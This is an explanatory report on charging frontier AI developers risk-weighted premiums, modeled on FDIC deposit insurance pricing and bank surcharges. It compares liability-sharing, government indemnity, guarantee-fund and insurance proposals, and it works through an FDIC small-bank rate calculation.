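# Risk-weighted premiums for frontier AI developers, modeled on deposit insurance pricing and systemic bank surcharges

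## What is a risk-weighted premium, and why consider one for AI developers?

A risk-weighted premium is a recurring payment into a common fund, based on how likely the payer is to cost the fund money and how much. Car insurers, for example, charge a driver with three accidents more than a driver with none. American banks pay such premiums into the Deposit Insurance Fund, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, uses to repay depositors when a bank fails. Several writers on AI policy want to charge frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, on the same principle.

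A key difference from deposit insurance is that an AI developer could do enormous harm to strangers while staying solvent. The FDIC's premium covers a bank's own failure, and the fund owes depositors nothing until the bank closes.

### One rate for every bank

Congress created the FDIC in 1933 and required it to charge all banks the same rate, a rule that lasted for nearly sixty years. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry et al., 2020) puts the original rate at about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits, or 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent). From 1950, when the fund had passed $1 billion, the FDIC returned part of the premiums to banks as rebates, but it stopped in the 1980s as bank failures mounted. Because the rate didn't depend on how a bank behaved, a bank with a cautious loan book paid the same rate as one that financed speculative office blocks, and the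 cautious bank's money helped cover the speculative one's losses. Economists call this a cross-subsidy.

Flat pricing also changes how banks behave, which is arguably a bigger problem than the unfairness. If a bank's owners choose risky loans that pay more over safe ones, uninsured depositors would notice and either ask for more interest or leave. Insured depositors have little reason to check because the FDIC repays them whatever happens, and under a flat rate the FDIC charges nothing extra for the risk. The owners keep the profit if the loans are repaid, but if the loans fail, the owners lose their stake and the insurance fund absorbs much of the remaining loss. Taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss is called moral hazard. It can arise even when an insurer collects the right total in premiums, because the insurer could still charge every member the wrong price. A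 study carried by Tax Notes, a publisher of tax analysis, distinguishes moral hazard from the separate problem of an overall premium level that is too low or too high, which subsidises or taxes the whole industry.

The rule changed after bank failures in the 1980s ran the fund down. In 1989 Congress set a minimum reserve ratio (the fund's balance divided by insured deposits) of 1.25 percent and ordered the FDIC to study premiums that varied with risk. The study, published in December 1990, favoured them. By 1991 the Bank Insurance Fund, a forerunner of today's fund, was insolvent by $7 billion and more than 1,000 banks were on the agency's problem list, according to *A Remarkable Turnaround*, a chapter of the FDIC's own history. That December Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which required risk-based premiums for the first time. The FDIC had to base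 each bank's assessment on "the probability that the deposit insurance fund will incur a loss", as quoted in the Minneapolis Fed's *A Brief History of Reserves and Premiums*. The deadline was 1994, but the FDIC started on 1 January 1993.

The FDIC's first risk-based schedule charged the soundest banks 23 basis points and the weakest 31, a spread the agency knew was narrower than the real differences in risk. Garnett and colleagues give two reasons. The insurance fund was empty, and because most banks were in the best class, that class had to supply most of the money to refill it. Steep rates might also have helped push weak banks into failure. Sound banks therefore still subsidized weak ones, though less than before.

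The Bank Insurance Fund reached its target in May 1995, and from the start of 1996 the best-rated banks paid a rate of zero. The fund's premium income fell from $5.6 billion in 1994 to $25 million in 1997, by the FDIC's figures. For almost ten years more than 95 percent of insured institutions paid nothing, because the law barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks once the fund was full. Congress removed the bar in 2006. Premiums can both raise money and put a price on risk, but under the old law most banks no longer faced that price once the fund had enough money. Anyone who designs a fund for AI will have to decide whether developers keep paying after it reaches its target.

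### Expected loss

To price risk, an insurer needs a number for it, and the usual one is expected loss:

expected loss = probability × severity × exposure

Probability is the chance that the bad event happens within the year, exposure is the amount at stake, and severity is the share of that amount the insurer loses if the event happens. US law follows this closely. The FDIC's *Assessments*, a rule proposed in 2010, cites the statutory definition, under which a system is risk-based if it reflects the probability that an institution causes the fund a loss, the likely amount of that loss, and the fund's revenue needs. The likely amount is severity times exposure. Revenue needs allow the FDIC to raise or lower every bank's rate and don't measure any one bank's risk.

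Two hypothetical banks each hold $10 billion of insured deposits. The careful one has a 0.1 percent chance of failing this year, and its failure would cost the insurance fund 20 percent of the deposits. Its expected loss is 0.001 × 0.20 × $10 billion, or $2 million, which is 2 basis points of deposits. The reckless one has a 1 percent chance of failing and would cost the fund 30 percent, for an expected loss of $30 million, or 30 basis points. A flat rate that covered both would be 16 basis points, so the careful bank would overpay by $14 million a year and the reckless bank would underpay by the same amount.

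The same figures can be used to measure moral hazard. Suppose a hundred banks of this size share a fund, and the insurer resets the flat rate every year to cover total expected losses. If the careful bank starts taking the same risks as the reckless one, the fund's expected losses rise by $28 million, but the bank's own premium rises by only a hundredth of that, $280,000. Under a risk-based rate, its premium would rise by the full $28 million.

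Expected loss is an average, and the loss in any actual year will differ from it. The careful bank costs the fund nothing in almost every year and $2 billion in the year it fails. An insurer can absorb such uneven losses if it has many members that seldom fail together, a large reserve, or a lender behind it. The FDIC has all three to some extent. Between 1934 and 1988 the United States had at least 13,000 insured commercial banks, and the 1991 law let the FDIC borrow up to $30 billion from the Treasury to cover losses, up from $5 billion.

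### A premium, a surcharge and a tax

Two other charges are easy to mistake for a premium. The differences lie in where the money goes and what sets the amount.

Suppose a bank has an assessment base (the quantity that the rate multiplies) of $1 trillion and a rate of 5 basis points. It pays $500 million into the Deposit Insurance Fund this year. Its shareholders do not get that money back, however well the bank does afterwards.

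A surcharge is extra capital that regulators require of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would damage the wider financial system. Capital is the funding a bank gets from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. A surcharge of 2 percent on $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier assets count for more) requires the bank to have an extra $20 billion of capital. The bank keeps this money and can lend it out, but the surcharge still has an indirect cost because shareholders usually want a higher return than lenders do. A surcharge is meant to make failure less likely, whereas a premium provides money for cleaning up after one.

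Much of the current discussion of charging AI companies concerns taxes, which go to the government and are based on the amount of some activity. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposed US excise tax on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The revenue would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many other options, including taxes on AI companies' revenue, on chips, and on the electricity that data centers use. A plain token tax rises in proportion to a developer's traffic, so two developers with equal traffic owe the same amount even if one tests its models for months and the other does little testing.

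Taxes can still help with some harms. Ramzanali points out that a tax can make data centers bear the costs they impose on their neighbours, and this should work well where the damage grows with the activity, as it does with emissions. The catastrophes people fear from frontier AI are less closely tied to usage, since a single answer that helps someone make a biological weapon might take only a few thousand tokens. If legislators instead based the tax rate on a developer's risk and set the proceeds aside for victims, the tax would effectively be a premium.

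### Why AI might need one

The argument for charging AI developers a risk-weighted premium starts with the size of a possible accident. A company cannot pay out more than it has, and limited liability means that its shareholders lose no more than they put in. The threat of a lawsuit therefore does not deter harm beyond what the company could pay for. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the damages judgment-proof, and even a developer that looks very rich can be partly judgment-proof if the accident is large enough.

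Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million. A safety measure that costs $100 million a year would halve the chance of disaster. This would reduce expected harm by $250 million a year but the developer's expected loss by only $25 million, so a developer that considered only its own finances would decline. If it had to pay a premium equal to the full expected harm, the measure would cut that premium by $250 million a year, more than the measure costs, and the developer would have a financial reason to buy it.

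How often the judgment-proof problem arises depends on the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to death or serious injury for more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The act's heavier duties begin at $500 million of annual revenue. A developer just over that line would need about two years of gross revenue to pay for the smallest property disaster that meets this definition. A company worth a trillion dollars could pay the same claim without much strain, so the problem would arise for it only in far larger disasters.

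Making it easier to sue raises the chance that a developer has to pay but doesn't change how much it can pay, so it helps only up to the same limit. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers draft legislation by a House Democrat that aims to make suing easier.

Competition also discourages safety testing, which takes staff, computing power and above all time, because a rival that skips it can release first. Delay matters more when leads are short, as they are at the frontier. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024, and basically every other frontier company had copied the approach by July 2025. A developer that had held o1 back for six months of further tests would have given up a good part of its advantage.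 A risk-based premium would offset some of that loss by charging the careful developer a lower rate, but this would work only among companies that pay into the same fund, and a rival under another government might pay nothing.

### Where the bank analogy strains

Because a developer can do harm without failing, several parts of deposit insurance do not carry over. A bank closure happens on a definite date, the insurer can calculate the shortfall, and the bank's own records list the depositors. After an AI disaster, there would probably first be a dispute over who caused it, and the RAISE Act expressly leaves developers free to argue that another person or factor was responsible.

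The measures of risk change as well. Capital and earnings are good indicators of whether a bank will fail, but they are almost useless for judging whether a model will help someone attack a power grid. A formula copied from deposit insurance would give its lowest rate to a developer with $100 billion in the bank and careless security, because that developer would have a tiny chance of insolvency. The G-SIB surcharge comes closer, since regulators scale it to the harm that a bank's failure would do to others, but it still addresses only harm that results from failure.

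The number of payers may be the most awkward difference. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier companies in the United States, against those 13,000 or more banks. Banks also fail often enough for an insurer to estimate risk from past losses. In 1992 alone, 127 failed, at an estimated cost of $3.6 billion. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophic losses, so someone has to estimate the probability without one, and an estimate ten times too high makes the premium ten times too high. So small a group also couldn't save enough for the worst case. The developer in the example above, paying its full $500 million a year, would need a thousand years to cover its $500 billion disaster. The premium could still give it a reason to be careful, but most of the compensation would have to come from the government.

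The comparison with finance holds up fairly well on the question of whom to regulate. Financial regulators supervise companies, whose products change too fast for product-by-product rules, and Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend the same approach for frontier AI. Their rules would cover companies that spend above a certain amount each year on research or computing, because a threshold on the computing power behind each model probably misses small but capable models such as o1-mini. They do not propose a premium, but one would fit their scheme with little change because it is a charge on a company.

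### Does anyone charge AI developers by risk today?

As of early December 2026, nobody in the United States charges frontier AI developers a risk-weighted premium. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. There is probably no such premium in the European Union, the United Kingdom or Asia either, though the evidence there is thinner.

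New York comes closest to charging such a premium. Under the RAISE Act, developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must pay pro rata shares of the state's cost of administering the act. They may not build or run a frontier model in New York without paying. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had already opened.

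This fee pays for the supervisor's time. It does not build a fund for victims, and the provision that creates it does not mention risk. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, even if one of them doubled the danger of its models. The act's fines do not scale with the harm either, because they are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office will, however, receive two kinds of information that an insurer would want before setting a rate. Large developers must send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

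## Who has proposed charging AI developers by risk, and how would each scheme work?

Legal scholars and insurance researchers have proposed most of the plans for charging AI developers by risk. The plans differ most in when developers would pay, with some charging them only after a disaster and others before each training run. Other proposals borrow from bank regulation for purposes other than charging developers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts six mechanisms of Basel III, the international capital rules for banks, to an early-warning system for models that labs use internally.

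### Billing the rivals after a disaster

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a disaster costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. He took the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, which use money from solvent insurers to pay the policyholders of failed ones. Each developer's share would be proportional to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs such as the computing power used in training, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a model, and revenue from AI products. For the formula, he cites the FDIC's practice of combining several financial and risk measures.

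Suppose a developer worth $50 billion causes $200 billion of damage. It pays everything it has, leaving $150 billion unpaid. Its four rivals split that amount in proportion to their riskiness scores, so rivals with scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10 owe $60 billion, $45 billion, $30 billion and $15 billion. The victims recover much more than the $50 billion they would get under ordinary liability. But if the rival that owes $60 billion is itself worth only $50 billion, it can't pay its full share, and the judgment-proof problem recurs with that rival.

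Under Friedman's scheme, developers would pay nothing until a disaster happened, whereas banks pay the FDIC in advance. Victims might therefore wait while rival developers tried to raise tens of billions of dollars, probably just as investors were losing confidence in AI companies. Friedman expects developers to prepare by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Many of the largest US law firms have done this, although they compete with each other. If the mutual charged its members by risk, they would pay something close to a premium instead of a bill after the disaster, but the developers themselves would set it.

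Friedman's main hope is that rivals would start to watch each other. A developer that may have to pay for its competitors' disasters gains from their safety too, so it might share tools for detecting dangerous model behaviour, which it has little reason to do now. Developers might also agree on common safety practices and outside audits. He thinks such agreements would probably survive antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove the doubt.

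Sharing the cost of disasters could also create moral hazard. Friedman's clearest answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals owe nothing until the responsible developer has paid all it can. In the example above, the developer loses $50 billion with or without the scheme, so the scheme gives it no new reason to be careless. The existing reason remains, because the developer still can't lose more than $50 billion. But competitors now cover the excess instead of the public, and they have engineers who can judge what the developer is doing.

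Friedman doubts that exhaustion is always the right trigger. A developer close to a major safety advance might be worth keeping in business, and its collapse could send its staff and technology to a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor. He lists other possible triggers: a fixed sum, a percentage of what the developer could pay, or a decision by a designated authority. Each would bring back some moral hazard. If the rivals' liability began at $20 billion, the developer in the example would keep $30 billion after causing a $200 billion disaster. To limit this, Friedman would consider treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer must repay, and restricting its access to government grants. Leaving the decision to an authority looks riskiest, because a developer that officials thought indispensable would have the least to fear from causing a disaster.

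Friedman also expects the formula to reward care, because a safer developer would owe a smaller share of a rival's bill. But the inputs he names mostly measure size. A developer that doubled its testing budget would owe the same share as before, and could reduce it only by training smaller models or selling less. Friedman warns that a safety rule with a fixed parameter threshold could soon miss dangerous models, as new designs reach the same abilities at smaller scales. Parameter count has the same weakness as an input to his formula. More elaborate measures exist, such as Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), which multiplies training compute by factors for a model's autonomy and reach.

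In his article for Lawfare, a legal affairs site, Friedman gives no weights for the inputs, names no agency to calculate the scores and sets no cap on what one rival could owe. The scheme also depends on the courts, because if they seldom hold developers liable, as he acknowledges, there is no excess to share.

### Asking experts for a price

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would collect the money much earlier. Under his AI Disaster Insurance Program, the government would indemnify developers, covering their liability for disasters too large for private insurers. Any developer that trained a model above a certain level of effective compute would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Effective compute is the number of computing operations multiplied by a government agency's estimate of the algorithms' efficiency.

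Trout wants to avoid a mistake he sees in how the US government used to charge nuclear reactor operators for indemnity. The fee was each plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number. Operators could lower it by choosing a smaller plant but not by running a plant more safely, so the fee gave them no incentive to do so.

Developers know far more about their own models than any agency does, so Trout proposes estimating risk through a regular survey of developers and independent experts, perhaps once a year. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would describe possible disasters and put a value on the harm from each. Respondents would then estimate how likely each disaster was for a model trained with a given amount of compute. If the estimated chance were 1 in 10,000 and the agency valued the harm at $500 billion, that disaster would add $50 million to the fee.

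Experts might answer carelessly, though, and developers have a motive to lie, since low estimates mean low fees. Trout would therefore pay respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns money if it turns out to be more common than the respondents predicted:

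information score = ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, and Prelec's full method adds a second score that rewards accurate predictions. The agency would multiply the scores by a sum of money to get the payouts.

To see why honest answers are rewarded, suppose the survey asks 100 experts whether the risk from a certain kind of model is high or low. Nobody knows the true answer, and the experts start out thinking the two equally likely. If the risk is high, 40 of them will have seen evidence that points to "high", compared with only 10 if it is low.

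An expert who has seen such evidence thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the danger is real, and so predicts that 34 percent of respondents will say "high" (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10). An expert who hasn't seen it puts the chance at 40 percent and predicts 22 percent. If the danger is real and everyone is honest, 40 percent say "high" against an average prediction of about 26 percent, so "high" is more common than predicted and earns a positive score. If the danger is remote, only 10 percent say "high" against an average prediction of about 23 percent.

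| Answer | Score if the danger is real | Score if the danger is remote |
|---|---|---|
| High | +0.424 | −0.832 |
| Low | −0.196 | +0.160 |

The expert with evidence of high risk expects 0.8 × 0.424 − 0.2 × 0.832, or about 0.17, from answering "high", and about −0.12 from answering "low". The expert without such evidence expects about 0.02 from "low" and −0.33 from "high". Both therefore expect to do better by answering truthfully. An expert's own evidence is a clue to what others have seen, so people who hold a view expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it expect. They therefore expect the group to underestimate how common their honest answer will be.

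This works only if each respondent believes that a large enough majority of the others will be honest, so Trout wants most respondents to be independent experts without a stake in the fees. The predictions must also come from private knowledge. If a published poll had shown that 40 percent of experts would say "high", everyone would predict 40 percent, the ratio would be one and the score would be zero. Trout would therefore bar participants from running their own surveys of experts just before the official one. He would also fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

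Developers are harder to keep honest because the fee gives them a reason to answer "low". In the example, a developer with evidence of high risk earns about 0.30 more points by answering honestly than by lying. If lying would save it $3 million in fees, the payout would have to exceed $10 million a point for honesty to be the better choice. Trout's alternative is for the agency to ignore a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee. A developer could then not lower its own fee by lying, but it might gain by overstating the danger, since that would raise its competitors' fees.

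The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards people for reporting what they believe, but their beliefs may be wrong. The kind of AI disasters Trout has in mind may be too rare to correct mistaken beliefs. He says the available studies of the method agree with the theory, but the method needs more testing.

The fee also resembles the nuclear fee that Trout criticises. He recommends basing it on effective compute, and his sample survey question is about any AI trained on a given amount of compute. Two developers with equal compute would then pay about the same even if one had much better safeguards. He refers to individualized fees but doesn't explain how the survey would distinguish one developer's precautions from another's. He also doesn't say how the agency would value a disaster, or what it would do about human extinction, which he notes even a government could not pay for.

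Trout wants the government to return much of the fee revenue to the industry by funding safety research through Quadratic Financing, a way of matching private contributions that favours projects with many backers. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and no match. Spending the fees this way helps research but leaves a smaller reserve for victims, and taxpayers would have to make up the difference. Trout likens the scheme to a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm that an activity does to others.

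### Funds that fill up before the loss

The oldest plan is also the closest to deposit insurance. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, recommended AI guarantee schemes modeled on the funds that protect bank depositors, investors and insurance policyholders. They were more concerned with gaps in the law than with catastrophe. Courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and some AI systems behave in ways nobody could foresee, so an injured person might sue and get nothing. Under their plan, the victim could instead claim from a fund, but accepting payment would mean giving up the right to sue.

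Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose that existing agencies each run a fund for their own sector. Participation would be compulsory, because a voluntary fund tends to attract the riskiest members. The AI industry would pay in advance, and they strongly favour contributions that vary with risk. They suggest basing contributions on the compensation that claimants could expect to win in court. They leave the other details open, declining to recommend limits on coverage and pointing only in general terms to financial regulation for ways of measuring a contributor's risk.

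Erdélyi and Erdélyi weigh the timing of payment more fully than Friedman does. If contributors pay in advance, the money is there when victims need it, but they may pay more than turns out to be necessary. Paying afterwards avoids that but burdens contributors when they are already in trouble. Erdélyi and Erdélyi chose advance payment partly because they thought AI crises large enough to empty a fund were highly unlikely, though they added that this might change. Friedman and Trout assume the opposite. A handful of payers couldn't save enough for the disasters Friedman and Trout describe, so the guarantee schemes would suit frequent, moderate harms better.

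Funds can also create moral hazard if contributions ignore risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives the example of the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, whose main income is a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout argues that such funds produce the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance and make sense only alongside strict regulation.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes covering losses in layers according to their size. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance. A shared pool run by the industry would absorb recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) would cover the rare extreme ones. Stetler's precedents include crop insurance and the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability. Under that act, if an accident costs more than a plant's private insurance covers, every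 large reactor operator owes a share of the excess, much as developers would under Friedman's plan.

In terrorism insurance, another of Stetler's precedents, the federal government provides reinsurance without charging anyone by risk. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Certain insurers must offer terrorism cover. After an attack, each pays claims up to a deductible, which is a percentage of its premiums, and the government pays most of the rest if damage exceeds a certain level. If total insured losses stay below limits set by law, the Treasury recovers much or all of its money by adding a charge to commercial insurance premiums in later years. That charge falls on policyholders generally, including those who did nothing to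 raise the risk, so a similar federal layer for AI would do little to reward a careful developer.

The terrorism program could help a scheme like Trout's, which needs a value for each disaster. Once a year the Treasury publishes a detailed scenario and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centers in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. Nearly all relevant insurers respond, and most have been required to since 2017. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI and point out that the whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. An expected loss also depends on the event's probability, which someone would still have to estimate because the exercise assumes the event happens.

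Political support for a federal layer may be the hardest part to secure. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a government backstop has more capacity for extreme losses than any private arrangement but the weakest near-term prospects, because no large AI loss has yet forced the government and insurers to act together. Without a federal layer, much would depend on Stetler's private layer, which works as a risk-based charge only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones.

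### Leaving the price to insurers

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that insurers mostly can't charge AI developers by risk. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance, which covers losses from events such as data breaches and ransomware. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss expanding this market, in the hope that insurers would give discounts for good security, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. Instead, insurers came to rely on long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly, or that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it has forgotten some old accounts. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security paid about the same as before.

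Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that competition discourages thorough assessments, because brokers and clients press for light ones and an insurer that investigates more risks losing customers. Insurers also learn less from incidents because the lawyers they hire sometimes keep findings out of the record so that plaintiffs can't obtain them. The jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risk to be even harder to assess, because there is less data and little agreement on which safeguards work. They would rather have governments require incident reports, audits and tests.

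Trout accepts that insurers may fail to price the safety of a particular developer's technology, but argues that a crude premium can still do some good. He distinguishes care, which is how cautiously someone does something, from activity, which is how much of it they do. For a driver, care is caution per mile and activity is the number of miles. A premium based on a company's size and scale of operations doesn't reward care, but it does rise with activity. Trout believes that competition drives AI companies to release products faster and more widely than is good for society, so a premium that slowed them down would help even if it couldn't make them more careful.

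Suppose five developers of equal size each cause expected harm of $200 million a year, and an insurer that can't tell them apart charges each one $200 million. If one of them doubled its deployment, its premium would rise to $400 million, so it would expand only if the extra business earned more than the $200 million of extra harm. Suppose instead that it could halve its harm with a safety measure costing $30 million a year. The insurer's total expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $900 million, and everyone's premium would fall to $180 million. The developer would spend $30 million to save $20 million, so it would decline.

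With only five members, the developer still keeps a fifth of the benefit of its own care. If all five adopted the measure, each would spend $30 million and save $100 million. This is a good argument for Trout's preferred insurer, a mutual owned by the developers, because its members could agree to adopt such measures and check on each other. He reports that mutuals account for nearly all the prominent cases in which insurers made an industry safer. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also favours a mutual, which would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research.

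Trout cites cyber insurers' continued profitability as evidence that crude pricing works. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the industry's loss ratio (claims paid as a share of premiums) was only 32.4 percent. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and premiums then rose too. These figures suggest that insurers set total premiums roughly right over time, but they don't show that insurance reduced the number of attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff had already granted that crude measures may be enough to keep insurers solvent.

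The activity argument may also weaken Trout's criticism of the tax on each barrel of oil, since that tax should restrain activity in the same way as a crude premium if the rate is high enough. The measure of activity also has to match the danger. A premium on revenue or number of users would hardly affect a developer that ran a dangerous model only inside the company, without customers.

Nuclear power gives the best evidence that insurers can do more. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium according to what the inspectors find, so more careful operators pay less. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude, whereas the latest government report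 at the time had estimated one in 20,000. Reactors change slowly, though, and an inspector's knowledge of a frontier model might be out of date within months. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, but he finished the research before he joined.

He doesn't expect a suitable market to appear by itself. From conversations with insurers, he estimates that a few would sell catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, or $18 million to $30 million on a $300 million policy. He doesn't expect them to offer much more than $500 million. He would therefore require the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have little independence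 from the company it is supposed to check. If developers didn't form a mutual, the government could threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

Trout doesn't give a formula for the premium, since the insurer would have to work one out. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, sees this as an advantage of compulsory insurance, because insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments, unlike safety auditors chosen by the developers. But many insurers currently prefer not to assess AI at all. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*,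 nevertheless expect AI insurance to start small and grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

Investors could also set the price. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, which a developer would issue through a separate legal entity. The entity would hold investors' money as collateral, and the developer would pay them a regular coupon, which works like a premium. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the collateral would cover the losses. Because the money is in place beforehand, it would not have to be collected from rival developers afterwards. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover for a licence. But the bond's terms have to define the catastrophe precisely enough for investors to price it, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists the lack of an AI-specific trigger as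 the main obstacle.

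## How does the FDIC turn a bank's condition into a price?

The FDIC publishes the weights in its pricing formula, so anyone with a bank's figures can follow the calculation, whereas Friedman's formula for sharing the cost of an AI disaster has no weights yet. The FDIC measures the bank's assessment base, scores its condition, converts the score into an annual rate in basis points, adjusts the rate for a few special features, and multiplies it by the base. It repeats this every quarter and bills a quarter of the annual amount. Banks pay some months after the period of risk the bill covers. For the quarter that began on 1 April 2011, the first under the present system, payment was due on 30 September.

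### The assessment base

A bank's assessment base is its average total assets minus its average tangible equity, which is roughly everything it owes to depositors and other lenders. Before 2011 the base was close to domestic deposits alone. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 widened it, so banks now also pay premiums on money they borrow against collateral. When a bank fails, lenders with collateral can recover their money ahead of the insurance fund, which leaves less for the fund.

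Suppose two banks each hold $50 billion of domestic deposits. The first has $55 billion of assets and $5 billion of equity, so its base is $50 billion. The second has $100 billion of assets and $9 billion of equity, and it borrowed the other $41 billion from non-depositors, so its base is $91 billion. At the same rate, the two banks would have owed about the same on the old base, but the second owes 82 percent more on the new one. The FDIC set the new rates to collect about the same total as before, so the change moved part of the cost from banks that rely on deposits to banks that borrow elsewhere.

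### What the examiners contribute

Every bank's rate depends partly on its CAMELS ratings, which are confidential grades from 1 (best) to 5 that examiners give for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The FDIC takes a weighted average of the six grades, with 25 percent each for capital and management, 20 percent for asset quality, and 10 percent for each of the other three. A bank with a 1 for capital and management and a 2 for everything else has a weighted rating of 1.5.

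Most of the other inputs come from the financial report each bank files every quarter. The FDIC combines them with the CAMELS rating differently for small and large banks.

### Small banks: a formula fitted to past failures

A bank with less than $10 billion of assets counts as small. Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026), a law firm's memo, describes the method for these banks as using seven financial ratios and the weighted CAMELS rating, which the FDIC chose because they help predict whether a bank will fail within three years. To estimate the weights, the FDIC fitted a statistical model to banks' ratios on past dates and whether each bank failed in the next three years. A ratio got a large weight if it differed sharply between the banks that failed and those that survived.

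For small banks that have been insured for at least five years, the FDIC turned the model into a formula that multiplies each measure by a fixed number of basis points, then adds the results and a constant. The table shows this calculation, using the current multipliers, for a hypothetical healthy community bank.

| Measure | Multiplier | Bank's value | Basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | 9.35 |
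| Weighted CAMELS rating | +1.519 | 1.5 | +2.28 |
| Leverage ratio (core capital ÷ assets) | −1.264 | 9% | −11.38 |
| Pre-tax income ÷ assets | −0.720 | 1.2% | −0.86 |
| Nonperforming loans ÷ assets | +0.942 | 0.5% | +0.47 |
| Foreclosed property ÷ assets | +0.533 | 0.1% | +0.05 |
| Brokered deposits above 10% of assets | +0.264 | 0 | 0 |
| One-year asset growth above 10% | +0.061 | 0 | 0 |
| Loan mix index | +0.081 | 70 | +5.67 |
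| Initial rate | | | 5.58 |

Brokered deposits come to a bank through middlemen, and depositors tend to move them for a better interest rate. The loan mix index weights the share of each type of loan by the industry's historical loss rate on that type, so construction loans raise the index much more than home mortgages do.

If this bank has $2 billion of assets and $180 million of equity, its base is $1.82 billion and it owes about $1 million a year. If its leverage ratio then falls to 7 percent and its nonperforming loans rise to 3 percent of assets, its rate rises by 4.9 basis points to about 10.5, and its bill nearly doubles. An extra point on its CAMELS rating would have added only 1.5 basis points.

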